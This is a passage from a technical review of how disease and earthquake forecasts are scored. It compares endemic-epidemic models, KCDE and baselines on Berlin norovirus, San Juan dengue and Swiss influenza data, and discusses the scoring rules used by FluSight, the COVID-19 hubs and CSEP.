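| Norovirus and rotavirus, Berlin | 12 for each disease | 156 weeks, 2015–2017 | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Dengue, San Juan | 1 | 208 weeks, 2009–2013 | 1 to 8 weeks |
| Influenza-like illness, Switzerland | 1 | 213 weeks, 2012–2016 | 1 week, and 1 to 30 weeks in four seasons |

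Only the Berlin test uses the multivariate logarithmic score. The other two concern a single count per week, so they are evidence about horizons but not about dependence between places.

### Norovirus and rotavirus in Berlin

Bracher and Held used weekly counts of norovirus and rotavirus, another stomach infection, from 2011 to 2017. They started with four years of data and refitted every model each week on all the data up to that point. The counts are small, with norovirus cases in Berlin averaging 63 a week between mid-2011 and mid-2016, or about five per district. The norovirus counts include only laboratory-confirmed cases, as Meyer and Held explain in *Incorporating social contact data in spatio-temporal models for infectious disease spread* (2017), and under-reporting is worst among people in their twenties.

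Bracher and Held compared two versions of the endemic-epidemic model. Both let infections spread between districts according to a power law. The *full model* estimates a separate epidemic level for each district. The *gravity model* ties this level to the district's population, so it has ten fewer parameters.

Their main question was how much the older counts help. A first-order model uses only last week's counts. The alternatives spread the weight over as many as five weeks, with lag weights $u_d$ that depend on a single parameter $\kappa$:

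- shifted Poisson: $u_d\propto\kappa^{d-1}/(d-1)!$
- triangular: $u_d\propto\max(1-\kappa d,\,0)$
- geometric: $u_d\propto(1-\kappa)^{d-1}$

A fifth version estimates each weight separately. Bracher and Held find $\kappa$ by refitting the rest of the model for different values of $\kappa$ and keeping the value with the highest likelihood.

The geometric weights have a simple interpretation. For one district with constant $\nu$ and $\phi$ and no limit on the number of lags, the expected count satisfies

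$$\lambda_t=\kappa\nu+\kappa\phi\,Y_{t-1}+(1-\kappa)\lambda_{t-1}.$$

The forecaster keeps a share $1-\kappa$ of last week's expected count and gets the rest from last week's actual count. Suppose $\nu=1$, $\phi=0.8$ and the count has been steady at 5, then jumps to 15. A first-order model expects $1+0.8\times15=13$ cases the next week. With $\kappa=0.57$, the geometric version expects 9.6. If the 15 cases were a fluke of reporting, the smaller reaction is better.

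In Berlin, every weighting scheme Bracher and Held used gave last week's counts a weight of slightly less than 0.6 for both diseases. Under geometric weights, the four earlier weeks would then get about 0.25, 0.11, 0.05 and 0.02. The time from one patient's symptoms to the next patient's averages only three to four days for norovirus and five to six for rotavirus, so transmission alone is unlikely to explain so much weight on earlier weeks. Bracher and Held also mention under-reporting and the weather as possible explanations.

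The next table gives average standardised scores one week ahead, relative to the first-order gravity model. Negative values are better.

| Disease and model | First-order | Shifted Poisson | Triangular | Geometric | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norovirus, gravity | 0.000 | −0.015 | −0.014 | −0.017 | −0.015 |
| Norovirus, full | −0.006 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.022 | −0.020 |
| Rotavirus, gravity | 0.000 | −0.017 | −0.012 | −0.019 | −0.016 |
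| Rotavirus, full | 0.003 | −0.015 | −0.014 | −0.018 | −0.014 |

| Reference model | Norovirus | Rotavirus |
|---|---|---|
| GLARMA | 0.000 | 0.011 |
| Seasonal baseline | 0.091 | 0.090 |

GLARMA is a regression model for counts in which each week's count also depends on past weeks. Unlike the endemic-epidemic model, it allows a high count to lower the next one.

Models with geometric weights gain 0.017 to 0.022 over the first-order gravity model. Across twelve districts, a gain of 0.022 adds up to a joint gain of 0.26 nats a week, which means the better model gave the observed count vector a probability about 30% higher. Part of that gain comes from the separate district levels. When each geometric model is compared with its own first-order version, the lag weights alone contribute 0.016 to 0.021.

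The permutation tests gave p-values of around 0.001 for this improvement. In the full norovirus model, the lag weights improve the score for the whole vector by 0.19 nats a week. If that is about 3.3 standard errors, as a p-value of 0.001 implies, the weekly differences have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 nats. The model with lag weights would then score better in only about 60% of weeks, so a short test could easily miss a real improvement.

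The evidence for finer differences between the models is weak. Geometric weights scored slightly better than the other schemes, but the p-values in the full models were between 0.07 and 0.11. For norovirus, the full model's lead over the gravity model had p-values from 0.097 to 0.19, and for rotavirus the two models hardly differed. Estimating the weights separately brought no benefit and increased the fitting time from four seconds to a minute.

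In fits to all seven years of data, lag weights also improved the AIC more than separate district levels did. Adding geometric weights to the gravity model, which takes one extra parameter, improved the AIC by 126 for norovirus and 93 for rotavirus. Adding the ten district parameters instead improved it by 64 and 36.

For norovirus, the seasonal baseline scores worse than the full geometric model by 0.113 nats per district, or 1.36 nats a week, so it gave the observed vector about a quarter of the probability that the full model did. The way Bracher and Held built the baseline may explain some of this gap. It has a separate level for every calendar week, estimated from only four to seven years of data, and the same seasonal pattern in all districts. They could not fit it to each district separately because the many zero counts led to degenerate forecasts. A smoother seasonal curve might have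 done better.

The gain from lag weights persisted at horizons of two, three and four weeks, with p-values from below 0.0001 to 0.007. For norovirus, the gain was about as large as the difference between forecasting two and three weeks ahead. For rotavirus, a three-week forecast with lag weights was roughly as good as a one-week forecast without them. These p-values do not account for the overlap between forecasts. If the overlap doubled the standard error, as in the earlier four-week illustration, a p-value of 0.007 would become 0.18 and one of 0.0001 would become 0.05.

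At these horizons, GLARMA still scored about the same as the first-order gravity model, and the seasonal baseline still scored far worse than every other method. The ranking in the Berlin test therefore did not clearly change up to four weeks ahead. The test did not include a method that fits a separate model for each horizon, like the one that overtook the endemic-epidemic model in San Juan.

The researchers had already seen the data for about half of the 156 test weeks. Bracher and Held took the full and gravity models from Held and colleagues, who had fitted and tested them on norovirus counts up to mid-2016. This matters less for the lag weights, because they were new and Bracher and Held chose the number of lags using only data from the years before the test.

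### How much of the Berlin score is about dependence?

One week ahead, each forecast is a product of twelve district probabilities, so the one-week scores don't measure dependence between districts. From two weeks ahead, the forecasts include dependence, but Bracher and Held report only the total score. Subtracting the twelve separate district scores from the total would have isolated the part due to dependence. This would have needed little extra work, because they usually stored the district distributions.

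A normal approximation gives an idea of the possible size. If every pair of $m$ districts has correlation $r$, a forecaster who gets each district right but ignores the correlation loses

$$T=-\tfrac12\big[\ln(1+(m-1)r)+(m-1)\ln(1-r)\big].$$

For twelve districts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 0.21 nats, or 0.017 per district, which is about as much as the lag weights gained one week ahead. For a correlation of 0.05, it is only 0.06 nats, or 0.005 per district. Dependence could be as important as lag weighting in Berlin or much less important, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

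Lag weights also change the forecast dependence between districts. Two weeks ahead, districts are correlated only because next week's counts are uncertain, and in each model the effect of that uncertainty is proportional to the weight of the latest week. If this weight falls from 1 to 0.58 and $\phi$ stays the same, the covariance between two districts falls to $0.58^2$ times its previous size, or about a third. In the earlier example with districts A and B, it would drop from 1.92 to 0.65. Part of the gain at two weeks could therefore come from correcting exaggerated dependence, as well as from better forecasts for each district.

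### Dengue in San Juan

For the second test, Bracher and Held used weekly dengue counts from San Juan, Puerto Rico. They fitted the models to 988 weeks from 1990 to 2009 and tested them on the next 208, which cover four seasons. Ray and colleagues had already found that their own method, *kernel conditional density estimation* (KCDE), did better on these data than a first-order endemic-epidemic model.

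KCDE weights each past week by how closely its recent counts and time of year resemble the present ones, and builds the forecast from the counts $h$ weeks after each past week. It does not assume a formula for how cases arise. It is a direct method because it uses a separate set of weights for each horizon.

KCDE used several recent counts and the endemic-epidemic model used only one, so Bracher and Held suspected that the comparison was unequal. They kept the endemic-epidemic model that Ray and colleagues had chosen and changed only the lag weights. This improved the forecasts at every horizon from one to eight weeks, and the choice of weighting scheme made little difference.

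| Horizon | Better average score | p-values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Endemic-epidemic with lag weights | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| 2 weeks | Endemic-epidemic with lag weights | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| 3 weeks | Almost identical | |
| 4 to 8 weeks | KCDE | 0.04 or less |

The ranges cover the different weighting schemes. The ranking of the averages reverses at three weeks, but the endemic-epidemic models' lead at one and two weeks could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for a true reversal is incomplete. The evidence for KCDE's lead is stronger, though the permutation tests probably overstate it. Doubling the standard error, for example, would raise a p-value of 0.04 to 0.30.

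Bracher and Held suggest that the reason is that KCDE's forecasts are direct and theirs are iterated. This is plausible, but it can't explain everything in their results, because GLARMA also iterates a single model and still performed differently from the endemic-epidemic models with lag weights. It was level with them at one week, somewhat worse at two to four weeks and somewhat better at six to eight. The form of the one-step model must therefore matter too. A cleaner test would be to fit the endemic-epidemic model separately for each horizon and compare it with its own iterated version.

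Another of Bracher and Held's results suggests that the best model for one week ahead need not be the best for later weeks. They tried lag weights from a published estimate of the time between successive dengue infections, which averages 15 to 17 days. These weights are 0 for last week and 0.2, 0.425, 0.25 and 0.125 for the four weeks before. The resulting forecasts were considerably worse than the first-order model's at one week ahead but slightly better at two to six weeks. Ignoring the latest count harms next week's forecast more than a forecast a month ahead. The weights they estimated from the counts were quite different, with the most weight on last week. They think factors such as the weather also shape the dependence between weeks.

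Poor calibration of the endemic-epidemic forecasts may also have contributed to KCDE's lead. Four weeks ahead, they gave high counts too little probability, so any method that gave those counts more, whether direct or iterated, would have an advantage.

The excess of high counts could also come from one or two unusual seasons, because a single outbreak that grows faster than expected can affect many overlapping forecasts. Bracher and Held caution that their calibration check strictly requires independent forecasts.

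The seasonal baseline was clearly worse than all the other methods in San Juan. Dengue counts there evidently help predict counts over the next two months, so an eight-week horizon is too short to show whether the baseline eventually does as well as the others.

### Influenza-like illness in Switzerland

Held and Meyer tested much longer horizons, using weekly Swiss counts of influenza-like illness from 2000 to 2016. They made 213 forecasts one week ahead. They also made one long forecast in each of the last four seasons, covering the 30 weeks from the first week of December to about the end of June.

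They compared the endemic-epidemic model with GLARMA, KCDE, an ARIMA model (a standard time-series method, applied to the logarithm of the counts) and Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook. Their baseline, the historical average, is a log-normal distribution fitted to the counts from the same calendar week in earlier years.

| Method | Average score, one week ahead | Average score, 30-week forecasts |
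|---|---|---|
| Endemic-epidemic | 7.71 | 9.25 |
| GLARMA | 7.71 | 9.12 |
| ARIMA | 7.73 | 8.88 |
| KCDE | 7.80 | not tested |
| Prophet | 8.03 | 8.91 |
| Historical average | 8.06 | 8.86 |

The endemic-epidemic model ties for the best score one week ahead but has the worst score over 30 weeks, while the historical average moves from last place to first. The endemic-epidemic model beats the historical average by 0.35 nats one week ahead and trails it by 0.39 over 30 weeks. Held and Meyer left KCDE, which did best at long horizons in San Juan, out of the 30-week comparison because it took too long to run.

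The scores in the second column are averages over the separate weeks, with horizons from 1 to 30, and not joint scores for the 30-week path, so they can't show at which horizon the rankings changed. The two columns also cover different times of year. The one-week forecasts include summers, when counts are low and easier to predict in absolute terms, but the long forecasts begin in winter. The historical average ignores recent counts, yet its score also worsens by 0.80 nats from the first column to the second. The endemic-epidemic model's score worsens by 1.54 nats, and about half of that may therefore be unrelated to the horizon.

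Four seasons are too few for a convincing test. All 30 forecasts in a season start from the same data, so a permutation test should swap the two methods' scores for whole seasons at a time. Four seasons allow only 16 patterns of swaps. Even if the historical average had scored better in every season, the two-sided p-value could not have been lower than 2/16, or 0.125.

The study's published code, HIDDA.forecasting's *Forecasting Swiss ILI counts using surveillance::hhh4*, gives the endemic-epidemic model's scores for the four seasons as 9.23, 8.47, 9.55 and 9.77. Its best and worst seasons differ by 1.30, more than three times its average deficit against the historical average.

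The code also shows how much the estimation method can matter. For the first season, HIDDA.forecasting estimates the score in three ways from the same 1000 simulated paths. Counting exact matches gives an infinite score, and the median week's score is also infinite, because weekly counts in the thousands are hard to match exactly. A kernel density estimate gives 9.28, and averaging the exact one-step probabilities gives 9.19. Averaging is the better method, but the code uses the kernel estimate for the four-season scores to save time. If averaging lowered every season's score by the same 0.09 nats, the endemic-epidemic model would still score 0.3 nats worse than the historical average.

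The fitted epidemic factor $\phi$ may explain the model's trouble. It varies from 0.47 in summer to 1.25 in mid-December and is above 1 from about mid-October to early February, apart from a dip at Christmas. When it is above 1, extra cases lead to even more cases the following week. With the fitted coefficients, 1,000 extra cases in the week before the long forecast starts add about 2,400 to the expected count nine weeks later. In the earlier persistence example, where each extra case adds 0.8 expected cases the next week, they would add only 134.

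Small errors in the factor grow in the same way. If the factor is 5% too high every week, the effect of the starting count is 55% too high after nine weeks. The historical average doesn't have this problem. It also had 12 to 16 earlier years of data, far more than the baseline in Berlin had.

The median peak in the endemic-epidemic forecasts was calendar week 5 in all four seasons. The actual peaks came in weeks 6, 8, 6 and 6, all later than the median but well within the forecasts' 95% range of weeks 2 to 16.

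Other measures rank the long forecasts differently. By the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which uses only the mean and variance, the historical average is still the best, but the endemic-epidemic model comes second. GLARMA is last by far because its forecasts were extremely wide. Around the peaks, they gave a 1% chance that weekly counts would exceed a level between 251,000 and 325,000, depending on the season. But when Held and Meyer judged only the forecast means, GLARMA had the smallest typical error. The historical average's win is therefore more robust than the order of the other methods.

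### Joint forecasts of norovirus by age group and district

More than one study has tested forecasts on the 2015/16 norovirus season in Berlin. Held and colleagues fitted models of varying complexity to the four previous seasons, for twelve districts and six age groups. They compared joint forecasts of the 2015/16 cases by age group, by district and by week, as well as forecasts of the total. Bracher and Held cite this work as evidence that modelling small units can improve forecasts even if only the totals matter.

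Held and Meyer used the same season but added up the districts, leaving six counts a week. They compared four assumptions about contact between age groups:

- *reciprocal*: contacts follow a survey, adjusted so that both groups report the same number of contacts with each other
- *homogeneous*: all groups mix equally
- *no mixing*: people infect only their own age group
- *power-adjusted*: the data determine a compromise between the survey and no mixing

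Held and Meyer used the logarithmic score for forecasts of each week's counts made one week ahead. They used the Dawid-Sebastiani score for two long-range joint forecasts. One, made before the season, covered all 312 counts in the 52 weeks, and the other covered the six age groups' totals for the season. For normal forecasts, differences in the Dawid-Sebastiani score convert exactly to nats. Applying that conversion here gives the following deficits against the no-mixing model over the whole season.

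| Contact assumption | One week ahead | All 312 counts | Season totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power-adjusted | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.03 |
| Reciprocal | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.19 |
| Homogeneous | 10.9 | 13.4 | 0.83 |

The first two columns are close because the score of a path is a sum of one-step scores. A model that is good one week ahead will therefore usually do well on a forecast of 312 counts over a year, which makes that forecast a less severe test of long-range forecasting than it looks.

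The season totals are a better test of long-range forecasts, and the forecasters' scores on them are almost equal. A simple forecaster who fits a separate negative binomial distribution to each age group's totals from the past four seasons scores only 0.11 nats worse than the no-mixing model and better than two of the four endemic-epidemic models. But one season's totals are a single observation of a six-count vector, so these differences are much too small to rank the forecasters.

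A forecaster choosing by AIC before the test season would have picked the power-adjusted model, but it came second to the model with no mixing. Held and Meyer explain this by fitting the models to all five seasons and comparing the fit in each one. The no-mixing model was behind the power-adjusted one by 5.9, 4.2, 0.4 and 0.03 nats in the first four seasons and ahead by 1.2 in the fifth. If they had tested on the first season instead, no mixing would probably have looked like a poor assumption.

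The models' relative scores also differed between age groups. According to HIDDA.forecasting's *Forecasting age-stratified norovirus gastroenteritis counts using surveillance::hhh4*, the homogeneous model had the worst average score one week ahead but the best scores for ages 5 to 14, 15 to 24 and 45 to 64. Its poor average came mainly from children under five and people aged 65 and over. An agency most concerned about nursing homes could reasonably choose a different model from one concerned about working-age adults.

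The norovirus studies share data and methods, so they do not independently confirm each other. Held and Meyer tested on the same season as Held and colleagues, and Bracher and Held included that season in the test period they used to compare lag weights.

### Later studies

More recent work covers more districts or models dependence in more detail, but does not add a second real-data test like the one in Berlin. Xu, Douwes-Schultz and Schmidt (2025), in *A Comparison Between Markov Switching Zero-inflated and Hurdle Models*, forecast weekly chikungunya cases in 159 districts of Rio de Janeiro. Chikungunya, like dengue, spreads through mosquitoes. Many districts report no cases for long periods, so their models let the disease disappear from a district and return, with a higher chance of returning if it is present in neighbouring districts.

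In Xu and colleagues' preferred model, a week without reported cases may mean that the disease is absent or that nobody detected it. This uncertainty about one district affects the forecasts for all its neighbours, which makes those forecasts dependent even one week ahead. Xu and colleagues found that this model forecast best and that both models with switching did much better than more traditional ones. But they averaged ranked probability scores over districts at each horizon, so their comparison doesn't measure how well the models forecast the dependence between districts. A joint logarithmic score would have included this, though it would be hard to estimate with 159 districts and many unobserved states.

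Moran and colleagues report multivariate logarithmic scores by horizon only for the simulated counts described earlier. They used all 208 weeks of the real Berlin norovirus data for fitting and scored no forecasts of those counts. In that fit, allowing for uneven infectiousness reduced the estimated overdispersion $\psi$ from 0.31 to 0.19, because a minority of highly infectious people now accounted for some of the extra variation in the model.

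Their estimates imply that dependence between counts one week ahead could be substantial. Suppose five cases in one cell each add 0.5 to next week's expected count there and 0.2 to the expected count in a neighbouring cell, and sources elsewhere add 1 to the expected count in each cell. With the Berlin estimates, $\theta=6.9$ and $\psi=0.19$, next week's two counts would have a correlation of about 0.4. Under the standard endemic-epidemic model, the correlation would be zero. Scoring both models one week ahead on Berlin's seasons after mid-2015 would test this directly.

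## Forecasting competitions for disease, earthquakes and armed conflict

In a forecasting competition, teams submit forecasts of the same quantities before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't tune their models to the test data. The organisers need a format and a score that suit every team, and this has usually ruled out the multivariate logarithmic score. The large competitions for influenza, COVID-19, earthquakes and conflict deaths have either scored each place separately or treated the counts in different places as independent.

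| Competition | Quantity forecast | Period | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FluSight, before COVID-19 | Share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, 11 US areas | 1 to 4 weeks ahead | Binned logarithmic score |
| European COVID-19 hub | Cases and deaths, 32 countries | 1 to 4 weeks ahead | Weighted interval score |
| CSEP | Earthquakes in the cells of a map | One day to ten years | Poisson log-likelihood |
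| VIEWS 2023/24 | Conflict deaths by country or map cell | 3 to 14 months ahead | Continuous ranked probability score |

### Influenza in the United States

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started FluSight, an annual influenza forecasting competition, in the 2013/14 season. According to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*, the CDC judged the first forecasts qualitatively and introduced the logarithmic score a year later.

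The targets were still based on a percentage rather than a count: the share of doctor visits by patients with influenza-like illness, nationally and in ten regions. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, describe the rules for 2017/18. Every week, each team forecast the percentage for each of the four weeks after the latest published data, as well as the season's onset, peak week and peak height. Because of reporting delays, the "one-week-ahead" forecast was for the week before the team submitted it.

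Each weekly forecast gave probabilities for 131 bins, most of them a tenth of a percentage point wide. The score was minus the logarithm of the total probability given to values within half a percentage point of the observed one, and was capped at 10. The half-point tolerance and the cap each make the score improper, as explained earlier. FluSight dropped the tolerance in 2019/20 (*Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*).

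The choice of which weeks to score also gave teams a reason to misreport. FluSight scored weekly forecasts only from four weeks before a region's season began until three weeks after activity last fell below a threshold. A team forecasting in November did not know whether the season was about to start, but its forecast would count only if it was. Its best strategy was therefore to forecast as if the season were about to start, which overstated the chance of high values.

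FluSight scored every region separately and averaged the results, so it did not measure dependence between regions. If the forecast errors in each pair of the ten regions had a correlation of 0.3, a forecaster who ignored this would lose 0.95 nats, or 0.095 per region, by the normal approximation used earlier for Berlin. The loss per region is about twice the lead of the best-known ensemble of 2017/18 over a simple average of all submissions, although FluSight's tolerance makes the comparison rough.

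Four teams built that ensemble as a weighted average of 21 models. They based the weights on the models' performance in seven earlier seasons and settled on the method before the season began. Reich and colleagues report scores as average probabilities, which convert to 1.09 nats for the ensemble and 1.14 for the CDC's simple average. The ensemble beat all its component models and came second of the 29 entries, behind a combination of human judgements.

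Forecasts in the competitions from 2013/14 to 2017/18 were most accurate one week ahead and got worse with each further week, up to four. In the seven seasons before 2017/18, more than half of the 21 models beat a seasonal baseline at one, two and three weeks ahead. Reich and colleagues do not make the same claim for four weeks, which suggests that half or fewer of the models may have beaten the baseline at that horizon.

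Their ensembles give indirect evidence on whether the models' ranking changed between one and four weeks ahead. One version used the same weights for all four horizons, and another used separate weights for each. If different models had been clearly best at different horizons, separate weights should have helped. In tests that left out one season at a time, both versions scored 0.90 to 0.91 nats, with the common weights slightly ahead. Any changes in ranking were too small or too irregular to improve the forecasts with seven seasons of data.

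Rankings changed much more between seasons. Ten models had at least one season in which they beat the model with the best overall average, so a team that wins a single season may just be lucky. Combining models offers some protection against relying on a lucky one. In 2015/16, an average of 14 models outperformed predictions from historical trends, according to *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*.

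### Why COVID-19 hubs collected quantiles

Bins work for influenza because organisers know roughly what range to expect. In 2020, weekly COVID-19 counts varied enormously between places and over time, and forecasters were working under pressure. Bracher and colleagues explain that a sensible common set of bins might not have been feasible. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams, instead asked for 23 *quantiles*, from 1% to 99%. For example, a forecaster's 90% quantile is the value they think the count has a 90% chance of not exceeding. The same format works for both small and large counts.

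Quantiles do not determine the probability of any particular count, so an evaluator can't compute the logarithmic score from them. Suppose a team's 97.5% quantile is 200 and its 99% quantile is 260. The 60 counts from 201 to 260 share a probability of 1.5%. If the team spread that probability evenly, an outcome of 210 would score 8.3, but if it gave 1% to exactly 210, the score would be 4.6. For an outcome above 260, the evaluator knows only that all the counts above 260 have a total probability of 1%, so the score could be anything from 4.6 to infinity.

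The hub therefore adopted the *weighted interval score*. The quantiles come in pairs, and each pair forms an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$. The score for one interval is its width plus a penalty if the outcome $y$ falls outside it:

$$\text{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac2\alpha\max(l-y,0)+\frac2\alpha\max(y-u,0).$$

The weighted interval score combines $K$ intervals with the error of the median $m$:

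$$\text{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The hub used $K=11$ intervals. A smaller example is a forecast with a median of 10, a 50% interval from 7 to 14 and a 90% interval from 3 to 25. Its score is 1.54 if 12 cases occur and 13.54 if 30 occur, which is outside both intervals. The score is proper and is measured in cases.

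Bracher and colleagues applied the score to one-week-ahead FluSight forecasts from 2016/17, after converting the bins to quantiles. KCDE, the direct method from the San Juan dengue test, scored 0.25 percentage points, and a standard time-series model scored 0.35. The forecasts were about equally sharp, but the time-series model received larger penalties for outcomes outside its intervals. Both models' intervals were conservative, and KCDE's 80% intervals contained every observation.

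FluSight later adopted quantiles too, when it switched from doctor visits to hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in 2021/22, and 12 of 18 in 2022/23. For most models, the scores and the coverage of the 95% intervals worsened at longer horizons. The ensemble ranked second in 2021/22 and fifth in 2022/23. Wolffram (2025), in *Collaborative Disease Forecasting in Real-Time*, also found that ensembles of COVID-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland were more accurate and better calibrated than individual models.

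In 2024/25, FluSight teams gave 23 quantiles for each of 53 areas at three horizons, according to *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes*. That is 3,657 numbers a week, and none of them describes dependence between areas. A health agency therefore can't work out the 95% quantile of combined admissions in two neighbouring states without assuming how they are related.

### How the scale of the counts changed rankings

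Like the energy score, the weighted interval score measures errors in numbers of cases, so large countries and epidemic peaks dominate its average. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue for also applying the score to the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes. This differs from the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of a probability.

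Suppose cases rise from 1,000 to 2,000 in two weeks. A forecast of no growth is wrong by 1,000 cases, and a forecast of 4,000 is wrong by 2,000. On the natural log scale, both errors are 0.69, because each forecast is wrong by a factor of two. In general, the log-scale error of a single-valued forecast is the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the forecast horizon. An evaluation on this scale therefore tests how well forecasters predicted the epidemic's growth rate.

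Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales using seven models from the European hub, with forecasts of cases and deaths from March 2021 to December 2022. They added 1 to every value because zero has no logarithm. For any single forecast, the models usually ranked in much the same order on both scales. When scores were averaged over countries and dates, the rankings differed considerably between the scales, because the log scale gives more weight to small countries and periods with low counts. The log scale penalized missing an upswing from a low level more heavily and overshooting a peak less heavily.

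For case forecasts two weeks ahead, switching to the log scale helped a model that often predicted too many cases. It hurt the hub's baseline, which often put substantial probability on zero, because this makes a forecast very wide on the log scale. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales. These results depend partly on data cleaning by Bosse and colleagues, who removed about 13% of the observations as reporting anomalies, along with a few extremely inaccurate forecasts.

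The two sets of rankings also agreed less as the horizon grew. The ranking could therefore change between one and four weeks ahead on one scale but not on the other.

The scale also affects any average over horizons. Bosse and colleagues fitted a relationship between the hub ensemble's score and the size of its forecast. For a median forecast of 10,000 cases, the fit implies a typical score of about 1,350 at one week and 5,040 at four. In a simple average over the four horizons, four-week forecasts would account for 40% of the total and one-week forecasts for 11%. The log scale reduces the dominance of large countries but not of long horizons, because the typical log-scale score still roughly triples from one week to four.

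The logarithmic score avoids the choice of scale, because it depends only on the probability given to the observed count.

### Simulated paths and point forecasts

A team can express dependence by submitting simulated outcomes that each cover several places or weeks. Hubverse's software accepts these, but the dependence affects a team's score only if the hub scores the outcomes jointly. The US project on SARS-CoV-2 variants does this by applying the energy score to vectors of variant counts. Those vectors describe the mix of variants rather than case counts in different districts, so the project doesn't test the kind of joint forecast that Bracher and Held made for Berlin.

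Simulated paths would also allow new targets, such as the week-to-week growth rates that Bosse and colleagues would like to score. The quantiles of growth between two successive weeks can be computed from a set of simulated paths, but not from a team's quantiles for each week.

Recent work on machine learning has mostly moved in a different direction. Panja, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCastBench*, compare 15 forecasting models on 40 public datasets, each with between 4 and 107 related series of disease counts. This is a retrospective benchmark and not a competition with live forecasts. The horizons depend on how often the data appear:

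| Data | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 7 days | 14 days | 30 days |
| Weekly | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Monthly | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

All four of its metrics score a single predicted value for each count. They are the mean absolute error, the root mean squared error, a percentage error, and the *mean absolute scaled error*, which divides a model's error by that of a naive forecast on past data. None measures uncertainty or dependence, so two forecasters who predict the same values get the same result even if one expects outbreaks in all districts at once and the other expects outbreaks in different districts to be unrelated. Panja and colleagues name probabilistic evaluation as future work.

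The two best models were TimesFM and Chronos-2, both pretrained on large collections of time series from many fields. By the scaled error, Chronos-2 had the best average rank at short and medium horizons, and TimesFM had the best at long ones. The difference between them was not statistically significant at any horizon, so these ranks are not evidence that the better model depends on the horizon. Performance changed more clearly with horizon for simpler methods such as random forests, which came close to the pretrained models at short horizons but fell behind at longer ones.

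The pretrained models may have had an unfair advantage. The datasets are public and the latest ends in May 2024, so the training data for Chronos-2, which appeared in 2025, could have included some of them. In addition, the other models ran with default settings and were given only 24 past observations at a time. A live competition would remove the doubt about the training data.

### Ranking earthquake forecasts by likelihood

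Earthquake forecasters began scoring whole maps of counts in the 2000s. The Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models project (RELM) collected forecasts for California, and the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) extended RELM's approach to Japan, New Zealand, Italy, the western Pacific and the globe. Each forecast covers a fixed period and gives a number for every cell, which is a square of the map combined with a range of magnitudes (*Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes*, 2012).

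That number, $\lambda_i$, is the expected count in cell $i$. To turn expected counts into probabilities, CSEP assumes that the count $n_i$ in each cell is Poisson and independent of the others. With the sign changed so that lower is better, the joint score is

$$\sum_i\left[\lambda_i-n_i\ln\lambda_i+\ln n_i!\right].$$

This is a multivariate logarithmic score, but one in which the organisers impose the joint distribution. In the difference between two forecasts, the factorials cancel:

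$$\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B=\sum_i(\lambda_{A,i}-\lambda_{B,i})-\sum_i n_i\ln\frac{\lambda_{A,i}}{\lambda_{B,i}} .$$

If two forecasts have the same expected total number of earthquakes, the difference between their logarithmic scores depends only on the cells where earthquakes occurred. A forecast that gave those cells twice the other's rate scores 0.69 nats higher for each earthquake. Dividing the difference by the number of earthquakes gives the *information gain per earthquake*, the usual way to report results.

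The assumption of independent Poisson counts fails because earthquakes trigger other earthquakes. The standard model of this process is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, which is similar to the endemic-epidemic model. ETAS adds a background rate to a contribution from every past earthquake. Each contribution increases with the earthquake's magnitude and fades with time and distance. A large earthquake near the border of two cells produces aftershocks in both, so the counts vary much more than Poisson counts and rise together.

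*Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better* (Nandan, Ouillon and colleagues, 2019) simulates earthquakes that each trigger 0.96 others on average. Even if large earthquakes triggered no more than small ones, the variance of the count over a long period would be $1/(1-0.96)^2=625$ times its mean, whereas a Poisson forecast assumes the two are equal.

Suppose two neighbouring cells have a 1% chance of sharing an aftershock sequence. If they do, the earthquake count in each cell is Poisson with mean 10. Otherwise both counts are zero. The expected count in each cell is therefore 0.1. Three forecasters know this but submit different distributions.

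| Observed counts | Poisson, independent | Right distribution for each cell, independent | Right joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 and 10 | 76.5 | 13.4 | 8.8 |

When the sequence occurs, replacing the Poisson with the right distribution for each cell improves the logarithmic score by 63 nats. Getting the dependence right improves it by another 4.6 nats, because the independent forecast multiplies by the same 1% probability twice.

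The Poisson score can still rank expected counts fairly. If a cell has true mean $\mu$ and forecast mean $\lambda$, the part of the expected score that depends on the forecast is $\lambda-\mu\ln\lambda$, which is lowest at $\lambda=\mu$ whatever the actual distribution and however the cells depend on one another. Nandan and colleagues call the score arguably improper because forecasters must submit a Poisson distribution that they don't believe. That objection is fair when comparing full distributions, but noise is the larger problem when comparing expected counts, since a single aftershock sequence can decide the ranking for years.

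### What simulated catalogues changed

An ETAS model can simulate *catalogues*, which are lists of earthquakes with their times, places and magnitudes. Nandan and colleagues used about five million simulated catalogues for each test period to give each of 7,682 map cells in California its own distribution of earthquake counts. They then compared two versions of the model, one using these full distributions and the other using Poisson distributions with the same means. The test periods were overlapping five-year periods and single years between 1999 and 2016.

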